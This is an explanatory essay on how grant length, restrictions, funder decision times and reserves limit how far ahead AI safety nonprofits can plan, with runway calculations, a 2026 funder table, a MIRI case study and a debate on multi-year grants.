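# Runway, reserves and grant duration: how funding terms limit how far ahead AI safety nonprofits can plan

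## How grants, reserves and runway fit together

AI safety nonprofits are charities and research groups that try to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Some test models for harmful abilities, while others study how to control them, advise governments, or train newcomers to the field. Many depend mainly on grants from foundations and wealthy donors, and a grant usually has an end date. Staff want to know whether they will have a job next year, and a research project can easily outlast the grant that paid for its start. A group's planning horizon is how far ahead it can make commitments it expects to keep. For a group that depends on grants, the funders' terms largely determine that horizon.

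### The basic terms

Suppose an eight-person group that tests AI models for hacking ability spends $100,000 a month and earns $10,000 a month from training workshops. Its burn rate, meaning monthly spending minus regular income, is $90,000. Its runway is the number of months it can keep operating on money it already has or that funders have firmly promised. With $900,000 in the bank, that is ten months. This assumes the group may spend every dollar on any expense, which is often not the case.

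The board of this invented charity has set aside $300,000 of the $900,000 as reserves, which would cover three months of expenses. Reserves are unrestricted money kept for shortfalls, delays or a wind-down. Closing properly costs money (notice pay, the rest of the lease, finishing work or handing it over), and a group that has spent everything on normal operations can't pay for it. In NFF's *State of the Nonprofit Sector Survey* (2025), which covers US nonprofits generally, 52% of respondents had three months of cash or less.

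A restricted grant pays only for a specified purpose. If the group receives $200,000 for a new hacking test, it may pay the researchers who build the test, but it can't move the money to an unrelated project that has run short. General operating support, also called unrestricted or core support, can go to anything within the group's mission, so the same $200,000 would cover two months of all the group's spending. A multi-year grant is a single commitment covering two or more years, such as $2 million over two years, which the funder may pay at once or in instalments. A renewal is a new grant from the same funder that continues support when the last one ends, such as a second $1 million after a one-year grant of $1 million. A renewal adds nothing to runway until the funder approves it, however likely it seems.

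### One grant, from first call to renewal

Suppose the group now seeks $1.08 million, a year of burn, from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a staff member usually spots a possible grantee and arranges the first conversation. If senior colleagues agree that the idea deserves a closer look, an investigation follows, typically taking one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time. Leadership then decides within a week or two whether to approve the grant conditionally.

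Coefficient then generally recommends the grant to another body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund, which carries out legal checks and sends the payment. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for US nonprofits, 40 for nonprofits elsewhere and 50 for US universities. If the first call takes place in early January and the investigation runs the full three months, the group hears in the second half of April and has the money around the middle of May, after using more than four of its ten months of runway. Complex and multi-year commitments usually need four to six months of investigation, so the grants that would let a group plan furthest ahead can take the longest to get.

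These times may now be overestimates. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes shorter investigations and fewer sign-offs, and mentions a $10 million grant that the funder approved 12 days after the first conversation. That grant was to help a Fields Medal-winning mathematician set up an institute, so an eight-person group should probably not expect the same speed.

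Before conditional approval, the group can't promise its staff anything on the strength of this grant. Once the grant is conditionally approved, the director could reasonably send a job offer. Coefficient Giving can't legally guarantee payment until the formal checks are complete, but over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through, and most of the exceptions were at the grantee's request. The start date needs more care, because Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* rules out charging the grant for expenses from before its effective date, which by default is the day the last party signs. A researcher who starts earlier has to be paid from other money.

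Once the grant is running, the group can promise salaries up to the termination date. By that date, it must have spent or formally committed the money, for instance through a signed contract or purchase order. If the grant is restricted, the group has to return whatever is left or get an extension, which it should request at least a month ahead. So a group that hires slowly can't keep unspent project money as a reserve. The reporting requirements are lighter. Coefficient asks for no formal written reports by default, though the law sometimes requires them, and its staff commonly check in every six months.

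Renewal then requires another investigation. The fullest public account of this stage is Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, which covers a different cause. The funder aims to start the renewal investigation at least three months before a grant closes and allows itself up to three months to decide on a full application, so a grantee could learn the decision in the last weeks of its grant. If the farm animal team decides not to renew, it often gives one more year of funding at the same annual level, but it doesn't guarantee this, and the AI teams may do things differently.

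Other funders make grants in scheduled rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A round takes six to eight months, and payment follows the announcement of recommendations (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). Applications for the 2026 main round closed on April 22, the recommendations came out on September 30, and applicants could expect payment by the end of December. Past grantees have to apply again, often to different evaluators, and late applications go into the next round. Smaller funding gaps are easier to fill because SFF also offers "Speculation Grants", which most recipients get within a month of approval.

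A nonprofit can also lose a recommended grant before the money arrives. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) records that SFF withdrew one recommendation three days after announcing it, and that the total for the round fell by about $1.4 million within two weeks.

### Why a nonprofit can't raise money like a start-up

A start-up with ten months of cash and a good plan can seek money from investors, who buy shares in the hope of profits or a later sale. A US charity has no such shares to sell. According to the IRS's *Inurement private benefit* page, no part of the net earnings of a 501(c)(3) organization (the tax category for charities) may go to a private shareholder or individual.

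Nonprofits can borrow. In *The Equity Capital Gap*, Miller (2008) drew on 25 years of running a lender to nonprofits and cited research showing that they use debt in about the same proportion as companies do. She found that unsecured loans of up to $5 million for day-to-day operations or growth were scarce. Debt works best, she argued, when it pays for something that lasts, like a building, or covers costs until expected revenue arrives. A loan might therefore suit a group with an approved but unpaid grant, but not one waiting to hear about a renewal, since the revenue that would repay it may never come. Miller also saw banks cut their nonprofit lending first whenever credit tightened, so a loan may be hardest to get when donations are falling too. Her figures are old, but her reasoning still applies.

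Fisman and Hubbard (2003) point out in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments* that a nonprofit has no shareholders to absorb losses in a bad year, so when donations drop it must either cut its programs or draw on savings. They measure those savings with a ratio close to runway, dividing net assets by annual expenses to get the number of years an organization could continue at its present scale on savings alone.

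Donors have some reason to be wary of such savings, because managers with a comfortable balance could spend it on pet projects or their own pay. As one remedy, Fisman and Hubbard consider having donors insist that the organization spend their money right away, which protects the donation but also removes the buffer. But managers often know their organization's needs better than donors do, and going back to donors after every surprise is burdensome.

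### Who funds AI safety nonprofits in late 2026

The table gives Manifund's estimates as of November 1, 2026. Manifund is itself a small funder and runs a platform for public grant proposals. Many of the estimates are best guesses, and some money appears twice where one funder gives through another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | How a group gets considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mostly the funder's own search; some open calls |
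| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | No application route for AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Own search; occasional calls, none open |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Mostly own search |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Application to a grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Rolling application, decided in rounds |
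| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | No open application |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Calls for proposals, none open |
| BlueDot Impact | almost nothing | $11m | Rolling application |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | Rolling application |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Public proposal |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2m | $4m | Rolling application |

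The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient accounts for more than half of it. The funding is more concentrated than the list suggests. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are Coefficient's main funders. He also provided $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's 2026 main round and is one of the backers of Lightcone Commons. A group with grants from all three has to wait for three separate decisions, but all three funders draw on the same fortune.

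Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety and security work since 2015. Most of the growth is recent. Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These figures cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and other work that brings people into the field). They don't include biosecurity, which Coefficient counts separately, and its description of them doesn't mention AI policy.

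Several similar-looking numbers measure other things. The "over $1 billion" in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) is for 2025 and covers every cause it funds, including global health and farm animals. Technical AI safety alone went from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In a hiring notice with a May deadline, Coefficient Giving (2026) put the combined 2026 figure for AI safety and catastrophic biological risks at around $1 billion. Manifund's $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two of Coefficient's public grant lists. The headline figures are also commitments, and Coefficient probably counts a three-year grant in full in the year it approves it. If so, the amount grantees can spend each year is growing more slowly than the totals.

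The estimates for the next two funders are less certain. Longview advises major donors and moves most of its money through recommendations. Its $200 million figure was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down, though it still expects 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025. In June, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November 1 it had not published a list of recipients. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mostly supports academic research. It was due to decide on two of its 2026 calls for AI safety proposals over the summer but had announced no awards from either as of November 1.

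The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a standard source of small grants, no longer exists. *Closing the LTFF* reports that its managers stepped back in August 2026 and decided to close it. Most of its last $3.7 million is going to existing applicants, largely through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million went to start its successor. Grants from EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* are typically $10,000 to $150,000, which would cover less than two months of the eight-person group's spending.

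Some newer funders decide quickly. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organization, takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000 and about four weeks on grants of up to $200,000 for new projects. In September, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund, which aims to give a first response within 21 days. Lightcone Commons, announced in July, runs rounds like SFF's and hopes to hold them monthly. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and looks for its own grantees.

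An established group can combine several of these sources. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its commitments for 2025 came from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, among others.

Whether the director of the eight-person group can offer someone a two-year contract depends on four funding terms, not only on how much money is in the field. The length of a grant sets the last month of salary it can cover, and any restriction on its use may rule out that salary altogether. The group uses up runway during the decision wait, the time from applying for a grant to learning the outcome. The reserves that funders permit it to hold determine how long it can keep paying people if the answer is late or is no.

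## Working out how far ahead an organization can plan

Before offering anyone a job, the director of a grant-funded group needs to know how long its money will last and how soon it must apply for more. The arithmetic for both is short, but knowing which numbers to use is hard.

### The calculation

Runway is free cash plus firm pledges, divided by burn rate. Free cash is money the organization may spend on any of its costs, and a pledge is firm if payment doesn't depend on anything still undecided.

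Suppose a group larger than the eight-person one spends $200,000 a month and holds $2.4 million, all unrestricted. It has no regular income and no pledges of further funding. Its runway is $2.4 million divided by $200,000, or 12 months.

The group can't leave its next application until month 12, or anywhere near it. Suppose its funder takes five months to decide, and closing properly would cost $600,000, as much as three months of normal spending. The group has to hear the answer while it still has that $600,000, which means by the end of month nine. Counting back another five months for the decision gives the end of month four:

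Time left to apply = runway − decision wait − months of spending that wind-down costs would absorb

12 − 5 − 3 = 4 months

So a group with a full year of money has four months before it must apply for more. Until it hears back, it can plan only nine months ahead, because without new funding it would then have to start closing.

The calculation uses the date of the funder's decision rather than the date of payment, because a group whose grant is approved no longer needs to keep its wind-down money and can pay salaries with it until the grant arrives. This works only if payment takes less than three months and the funder doesn't change its mind. SFF did change its mind about one recommendation this autumn.

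The four months also leave no time to try a second funder if the first says no. That would require two waits of five months plus three months for the wind-down, or 13 months in all, and the group has only 12 on the first day. Its director should therefore apply to several funders at once, even though each application takes staff time.

### What one new hire changes

Now the group hires a researcher who costs $20,000 a month, including payroll taxes, benefits and computing. Monthly spending rises to $220,000 and runway falls to 10.9 months. The group would also owe the new researcher notice pay, so the wind-down cost rises to $660,000, which is still three months of spending. That leaves the group 2.9 months to apply.

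| | No new hires | One hire | Five hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly spending | $200,000 | $220,000 | $300,000 |
| Runway | 12 months | 10.9 months | 8 months |
| Planning horizon without new money | 9 months | 7.9 months | 5 months |
| Time left to apply | 4 months | 2.9 months | none |

The first hire raises spending by 10% and shortens the runway by 9%, but it cuts the time left to apply by 27%, because the funder still takes just as long to decide. If five people were hired at once, the group would have to apply on the day they started.

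A board can also start with the runway it wants and work out how much money that requires. If it requires 12 months of runway, the group needs another $240,000 in the bank before it can hire the $20,000-a-month researcher. If it requires two years, the group needs another $480,000. A longer runway makes each job safer, but the same money pays for fewer jobs.

### A real case: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

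The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has published enough figures to serve as a real worked example. For about two decades it mostly did technical research on making very advanced AI safe. It now tries to persuade governments and the public that the race to build AI far smarter than people must stop.

MIRI has planned by runway for years. According to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), it had previously set its fundraising targets to keep one year of runway, but raised this to a year and a half because it had grown. It then worked out how fast it could hire without dropping below that. Raising $625,000 would pay for the growth it planned in 2018, and $850,000 would cover 2019 as well. With $1.25 million, it could add people about twice as fast. MIRI counted the next $1.25 million instalment of a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient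 Giving) but left out large surprise gifts, which it thought unwise to rely on.

In 2019, MIRI wanted 15 to 18 months of reserves so that it could "make and stand behind our salary and other financial commitments" (MIRI, 2019). It missed that year's $1 million fundraising goal, but according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), it still had reserves for 1.2 to 1.4 years and could go ahead with most of its growth plans.

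By 2024 MIRI aimed to hold at least two years of reserves, far more than most US nonprofits do. It could afford this mainly because of gifts it received in 2020 and 2021. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes the largest, $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of it a year from 2021 through 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. Under these terms MIRI couldn't have used the gift to double its staff in 2022, but it knew four years ahead that it would have money in 2025.

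Restrictions of this kind make it harder to tell from an organization's accounts how much cash it can freely spend. At the end of 2024, MIRI held $15.0 million in cash, investments and similar assets. MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025) subtract $6.3 million of restricted money from this and count the remaining $8.7 million as available for general use within a year. At $7 million a year, the top of MIRI's spending forecast for 2025, $8.7 million would last 15 months, while the full $15.0 million would last almost 26.

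The longer figure is the better guide here because nearly all of the restricted money was restricted only by date, and most of it was about to become available. MIRI (2024) counted $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, and dropped its plan to run a fundraiser that year. An outsider who relied on the $8.7 million figure would have thought MIRI needed money fairly soon.

### MIRI's $6 million gap

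A year later, MIRI did need to raise money. In December 2025, it expected to end the year with $10 million (MIRI, 2025). Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, so it set a fundraising target of $6 million to bring its reserves to $16 million, enough for two years. The upper end of its budget projections was more than $10 million a year. A stretch target of $10 million would have brought its reserves to $20 million, or two years at that higher level.

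With $10 million in hand, MIRI had a runway of 15 months at the median budget and 12 at the higher one. MIRI divides this sum by its whole budget without subtracting income, but its regular income is small (sharing its office brought in $244,000 in 2025). Partly because of money, it was already unsure whether it would hire "one or two new comms team members, or many more".

In a hiring notice from the same period, MIRI (2025) hoped to add between two and eight people within three months, with most salaries between $80,000 and $160,000. Two people at the bottom of that range would cost $160,000 a year before taxes and benefits, and eight at the top would cost $1.28 million. Under the two-year rule, MIRI would want about $320,000 in the bank for the two hires or nearly $2.6 million for the eight, so how many people it could hire depended a good deal on the result of the fundraiser.

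SFF had offered up to $1.6 million towards the target, matching each dollar that other donors gave by December 31. MIRI could count on none of this when the fundraiser began, and on only about a third of it by Christmas Eve, when donors had given $515,000. Another $1.29 million arrived in the last week, including $582,000 on December 31. Without that last day's donations, MIRI would also have lost about $380,000 of the match, for a total loss of nearly a month and a half of spending. It is therefore risky to hire based on a matching grant before the donations come in.

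Donors eventually gave $1.8 million, which secured the full match and brought the total to $3.4 million. This was the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser, but only a little over half of the target. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January to close the gap. Shortly afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

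The table shows MIRI's runway from January 1, 2026, treating each gift as if MIRI already had it on that date.

| | Money available | Runway at $8m a year | Runway at $10m a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fundraiser | $10.0m | 15 months | 12 months |
| With donations and the match | $13.4m | 20 months | 16 months |
| With the $2.9m gift | $16.3m | 24 months | 20 months |
| With Moskovitz's $10m | $26.3m | 39 months | 32 months |

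MIRI's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that at the end of December it had $11.95 million available within a year, close to the $10 million it had forecast plus the $1.8 million from donors. The matching funds were probably not yet in the accounts, since MIRI recorded only $0.8 million in grants and contracts for the whole year. MIRI says its reserves "roughly tripled", which slightly overstates the increase, since $26.3 million is about 2.6 times $10 million.

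The accounts also allow a rough estimate of what closing would have cost. At the end of 2025 MIRI still owed $736,000 in lease payments, and three months' pay for all its staff would have added about $1.1 million. Together these equal just under three months of spending at $8 million a year. If MIRI had kept that much in reserve and relied on a funder that takes eight months, the long end of SFF's range, it would have had to apply by about the end of September 2026 with a 20-month runway, or by the spring of 2028 with a 39-month one.

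MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money to keep a healthy runway. After the two large gifts, it expected to be "much more confident in making new hires". Under its two-year rule, $26.3 million would support a budget of about $13 million a year, well above the top of its December projections.

It's harder to tell what MIRI has done with this freedom. In June it introduced AI StopWatch, which publishes daily news and commentary on AI, and MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) says the donations will allow "bigger, bolder plans". But in December, before the gifts, MIRI already wanted someone to follow AI news, so it might have started something similar anyway. Its statements about hiring express greater confidence but don't give a number of new staff.

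MIRI couldn't have planned for this outcome. Two donors gave $12.9 million of the $16.3 million it gained, and both gifts came after the fundraiser ended. Counting on either gift would have been unwise by MIRI's own 2017 rule.

### How wrong the burn rate can be

A runway of 24 months sounds precise, but it depends on a spending forecast, and MIRI's forecasts have often missed.

| Year | MIRI's forecast | What it spent |
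|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5m | about $1.9m |
| 2019 | $4.4–5.5m | about $6m |
| 2024 | $5.6m | $6.5m |
| 2025 | $6.5–7m | $7.7m |

The last two results come from audited accounts, which may treat some costs differently from MIRI's budgets. In December 2025, MIRI's own estimate for the year was $7.1 million. The errors are still large enough to matter, because a group with 24 months of runway that spends 10% more than planned will run out of money in less than 22 months.

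Much of the uncertainty comes from staffing. In 2017 MIRI spent less than it expected because more researchers left, and in 2024 it attributed the uncertainty in its next forecast mostly to hiring. New hires also cost less in their first year if they join partway through it. MIRI's $8 million median forecast for 2026 included $0.6–1 million for new staff, but MIRI assumed that they wouldn't all start on January 1, so the same people would cost more in 2027.

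The value of an organization's reserves can also change. MIRI keeps most of its reserves in investments, which earned it $1.8 million in 2025, enough to cover nearly three months of spending. In 2024, a good stock market helped it stay above two years of reserves without a fundraiser. A bad year could shorten its runway by as much, and share prices might well fall at the same time as donations.

### Why funders take so long to decide

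A group has some control over its spending but very little over how long a funder takes. For the group spending $200,000 a month, that wait greatly affects how far ahead it can plan.

| Funder's timing | Decision wait | Time left to apply | After one hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's 12-day example | 12 days | 8.6 months | 7.5 months |
| Lightcone Commons, applying just before the deadline | 2 months | 7 months | 5.9 months |
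| Lightcone Commons, applying just after it | 5 months | 4 months | 2.9 months |
| SFF, at the long end of its range | 8 months | 1 month | already too late |

The Lightcone figures come from the launch plan in Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), which scheduled a round every three months. Applications for the first round had to arrive before August 22, and recommendations were due by October 22. An application that arrived a day late would go into the next round, so the wait for an answer would be about five months instead of two. Funders then have up to two months to pay, and the group could cover that period with its wind-down money. If Lightcone manages the monthly rounds it now hopes for, a late applicant would lose only about a month.

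Waits also depend on how many people a funder has to read applications. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed this year, received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. Bergal, who chaired the fund, described the effects in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). Most of the fund's managers worked on it for three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs. The fund had also switched from three rounds a year to accepting applications at any time. Bergal thought this gave it better projects to choose from but left the managers with many more deadlines to track. Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors, collapsed in late 2022. More people applied to the fund, and each decision became harder because there was less money in the field.

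The fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but its mean over its whole history was 54 days. Bergal warned that the mean was unstable, and the two figures cover different periods. Still, a few applicants clearly waited a very long time. A group deciding when to apply should allow for a slow answer, since its own application may be one of the slow ones.

Funders can also run short of money. In mid-2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was spending about $1 million a month and had just under $1 million in reserves, which gave it about one month of runway. Unsure of its future income, it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants it considered good enough to fund. Those applicants no longer had a date by which they would get a decision. One person who had applied at the end of April wrote that two emails over the following four months had gone unanswered, and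 a fund manager apologized. Late funding decisions affect organizations as well as individuals, and the research group Apart Research has had to cope with one.

Sometimes a funder stops processing applications for a while. During a merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism, EA Funds planned to wait until at least August 1 to process requests submitted after May 9, according to *EA Funds grantmaking pause runs 1 June–31 July*. Anyone who applied on May 10 had to add nearly 12 weeks to the usual wait.

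In 2026 the larger funders have had plenty of money but too few staff to give it away. In the spring Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for a grantmaker hiring round because too few people had applied. It expected each new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. One of its managers explained that a group could be short of money even when Coefficient liked its work, because the group's renewal or expansion was in a queue and nobody had time to investigate it. Later in the year Coefficient Giving still described staff time as its main constraint.

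One critic of Coefficient's hiring appeal disputed that this shortage has to cause delays, pointing out that SFF brings in temporary evaluators who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to well-known groups. The manager replied that much of the new staff's time, at least on one team, would probably go into working out which organizations should exist and finding people to start them, which takes longer per dollar than responding to applications. If so, the new hires may shorten the queue for existing grantees less than you would expect from their number.

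*Closing the LTFF* argues that a shortage of evaluators' time probably isn't the biggest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well, and that it matters more whether people in the field notice important ideas that others have missed. That may be right about how well the money is spent, but evaluators' time still matters a lot to a group with nine months of cash, which needs someone to read its application.

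Coefficient Giving has tried to make more decisions with its existing staff. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and Coefficient has removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants well above its bar. Strong applicants should therefore gain the most. Groups with a less clear-cut case may still face a long investigation.

The Long-Term Future Fund's successor is trying to use full-time staff to answer applicants quickly and reliably, because people who can't get funding in time may choose a PhD or a safer job instead, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The new fund's team hasn't yet promised a response time and has warned that the first few months will be slower.

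A small early grant may help a group that has left its application too late. Lightcone Commons lets funders give chosen people a budget for immediate grants between rounds. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 awarded to that project in the next round goes back into that person's budget. If the project is awarded nothing in that round, it keeps the money and the budget stays $10,000 smaller. The group spending $200,000 a month, however, would need an early grant of $200,000 to gain one more month.

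## One-year grants, multi-year grants and what AI safety funders give

A funder that likes a three-year research program can pay for all of it with one grant, or fund one year and decide later whether to give more. For the group spending $200,000 a month, three years would cost $7.2 million. The funder may pay the same total either way, but only the single grant lets the group offer a researcher a two-year contract on the first day.

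### What a three-year grant changes

A group on one-year grants needs two renewals to fund a three-year program. If the funder has an 80% chance of approving each renewal, the group has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of being funded for all three years. It looks fairly safe in any one year, but it has a 36% chance of losing its funding before the program ends. With a three-year grant, it is almost certain to get all three years.

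| Chance of each yearly renewal | Chance of three full years | Chance of five full years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 60% | 36% | 13% |

The 80% is only an assumption, and real rates can be far lower. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 20% of renewal applications succeed in a given year at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Scientists can revise a rejected application and try again. NIH grants also usually last four or five years, so a scientist has to apply for renewal much less often than a group on one-year grants.

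Grant length also changes when the group has to apply. If its funder takes five months to decide and closing would cost three months of spending, a group on one-year grants must apply by the end of months 4, 16 and 28. With three years of money paid at the start, it needs to apply only by the end of month 28, and on the first day it can plan 33 months ahead instead of nine. Avoiding two investigations at Coefficient's typical 20 hours each saves only about a week of work. The later deadline probably matters more, because the group doesn't have to first argue for renewal in month four, when some of the people it hired for the program may have only just started.

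A longer grant moves much of the risk that something goes wrong from the group to the funder. On one-year grants, the group and its staff lose out if the funder's income falls or its strategy changes. Under a three-year grant, the funder has to keep paying even if the work disappoints or a better use for the money turns up. A large foundation can usually bear this risk more easily than the group can, because the foundation has many grantees, while each of the group's employees has only one job. A small fund that raises its own money each year is less able to bear it than a large foundation.

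### Instalments and staggered end dates

A funder may pay a three-year grant in instalments, such as $2.4 million at the start of each year. If the funder has committed to the later instalments unconditionally, they count towards runway. If they depend on the funder's view of the group's progress, or on next year's budget, the group has something between a three-year grant and three one-year grants.

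Before 2025, the NIH approved most projects for several years but committed the money about 12 months at a time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026), the agency had "no legal obligation" to pay for the next year, although scientists didn't have to compete for it again. The NIH still paid for most projects to the end, and from 2012 to January 2025 it terminated fewer than six grants midway. But by April 10, 2026, its parent department had terminated 1,392 NIH grants with $539 million still unspent, though many terminated or paused grants later resumed. A group with a multi-year grant should therefore check what could stop the next payment, even if its funder has almost never stopped one.

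Paying a grant in full at the start is safer for the grantee but leaves less money for other applicants in the first years. When the NIH began paying for more projects this way in 2025, the share of successful applications for research project grants fell from 19% to 13%, even though overall funding was similar. Applications also rose by 13%, but that alone would have lowered the success rate only to about 17%, so most of the fall probably came from the new policy. Congress has since limited how much the NIH may commit this way in 2026.

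A simple budget explains the fall. Suppose a funder has $12 million a year and each of its grantees needs $1 million a year. With one-year grants, it can support 12 groups. If it switches to paying three years in advance, each grant costs $3 million, so it can afford only four in the first year. It adds four more in each of the next two years and is back to 12 groups by the third. But from then on only four places open up each year instead of 12, which makes it harder for a new group to get funding. Yearly instalments would let the funder support all 12 from the start, but would commit its next two years of income. A funder growing as fast as Coefficient Giving can lengthen its grants without dropping anyone, because new money covers the difference.

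A group is safer if its grants don't all end together, whatever their length. Suppose three funders each give our group $800,000 a year, and each has an 80% chance of renewing, independently of the others. There is a 49% chance that at least one refuses, but less than a 1% chance that all three do. If the grants last three years and end in different years, only one comes up for renewal each year, and a refusal costs the group a third of its budget. The group could probably survive that by leaving jobs unfilled and dropping a project.

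The weak part of this calculation is the assumption that renewals are independent. Funders may rely on the same donors or the same stock market, in which case one piece of bad news could affect every renewal.

Tham and colleagues provide good evidence that a second grant protects staff. They studied the NIH's standard research grant, the R01, and included only grants that the NIH eventually renewed. Between 2005 and 2018, more than 20% of these had a gap of over 30 days before the new money arrived. The researchers linked university payrolls to tax records and compared people in laboratories that had a gap with people in similar laboratories that didn't.

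In laboratories with a single R01, a funding gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. About half of these people appear to have left the country. Those who stayed and kept working earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding continued. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were affected most, and the study found no effect on faculty employment. In laboratories with several R01s, a gap had no measurable effect on anyone's job or pay.

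Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that laboratories with one grant couldn't cover a gap of even a month or two. One scientist told the researchers about a technician who had to look for another job and had already started it when the money came through. All of these grants were eventually renewed, so the laboratories lost people because the money was late.

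### Ryan Carey's case for longer grants

In about 2023, Ryan Carey proposed that funders make more grants of two to five years, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in AI safety use. He had heard that organizations and individuals with strong track records were still applying for one year of funding at a time, because funders had refused them longer grants or because they expected a refusal. He argued that longer grants would save applicants and evaluators time and help grantees plan, but he thought the biggest benefit would be job security, which people value more as they get older, especially if they have children. He suggested that grantmakers could easily overlook this because most of them have permanent jobs.

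He also argued that security could be cheap to provide, because some people had applied every year without ever being refused and would probably return any money they didn't need. If a funder is nearly certain to renew a grant, making the grantee reapply each year takes up both sides' time and saves the funder very little money.

Several people who replied had experienced the problem themselves. S. E. Montgomery wrote that job security was a huge reason for moving away from grant-funded work. Another commenter misjudged the funding situation, applied late and was turned down, and so had to stop doing safety research for a while. These are anecdotes, and people who had bad experiences with short grants were probably more likely to reply.

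The main dissenter, a commenter named Austin, thought job security has downsides that are easy to miss. A funder that promises a senior person $300,000 over three years can't give the second and third years' money to a newcomer who turns out to be better. He also pointed out that many funders don't have years of money in the bank, and that their donors complain if they seem to be holding on to it. For example, according to the same discussion, the Centre for Effective Altruism briefly offered two-year renewals to groups that build local communities, then dropped them because its own funding was uncertain.

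Austin compared grants to ordinary American jobs, which an employer can end at almost any time. Another commenter, Larks, replied that a job that continues unless someone ends it is very different from a one-year contract with an invitation to reapply. On paper, the contract gives about 50 more weeks of security than a job with two weeks' notice, but many people would still prefer the job because they expect to keep it.

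This brought the two sides closer together. Austin was interested in monthly grants that renew by default, and Montgomery suggested long grants that either the funder or the grantee could end with notice. Whether such a grant would help an organization depends on how much notice it gets. The group in our example needs five months to hear from another funder and three months of money to shut down, so it would want at least eight months' notice. A grant that the funder could stop at the end of any month would be worse for it than an ordinary one-year grant.

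Another commenter proposed that each grant should automatically shrink instead of stopping, so that a grant of $1 million this year would be followed by $200,000 the next. Our group's $2.4 million grant would then be followed by $480,000, which would cover most of the cost of closing and move the deadline for the next application from month four to the middle of month seven. This seems good value for a funder that doesn't want to commit to a second full year.

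Aaron Scher thought Carey was probably right overall but raised a different objection. Someone with two more years of guaranteed funding for a project has a reason to continue it even after a better one appears. People who have to apply every year face much the same paperwork whether they continue or switch, so they may be more willing to switch. Scher thought this could matter a good deal for people early in their careers, who move between projects anyway, and much less for people who have worked on one thing for a long time. He also thought switching easily could be harmful if everyone moved to whichever topic a prominent person had just become excited about.

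Carey agreed that one-year grants seemed fine for people early in their careers. He wrote that they are more likely to need to change projects, less likely to deserve several years of funding, and on average less in need of job security. He still found one-year funding hard to justify for people and organizations with significant track records.

This seems about right, although the objection about switching is partly an objection to restricted grants. A three-year grant for one project ties a group to that project, but if the group may spend the money on anything within its mission, it can change course without worrying about next year's salaries.

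### Why a funder may want to wait

A funder can also benefit from waiting to commit money, because it may know more next year. Suppose it thinks a new project has a 60% chance of going well. If it commits $3 million over three years, it spends $3 million whatever happens. If it gives $1 million for the first year and renews for two more only if that year goes well, it expects to spend $2.2 million, and if the year goes badly it has $2 million left for something else. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V*, an essay about science funding, also credits shorter grants with letting funders move money to new proposals faster.

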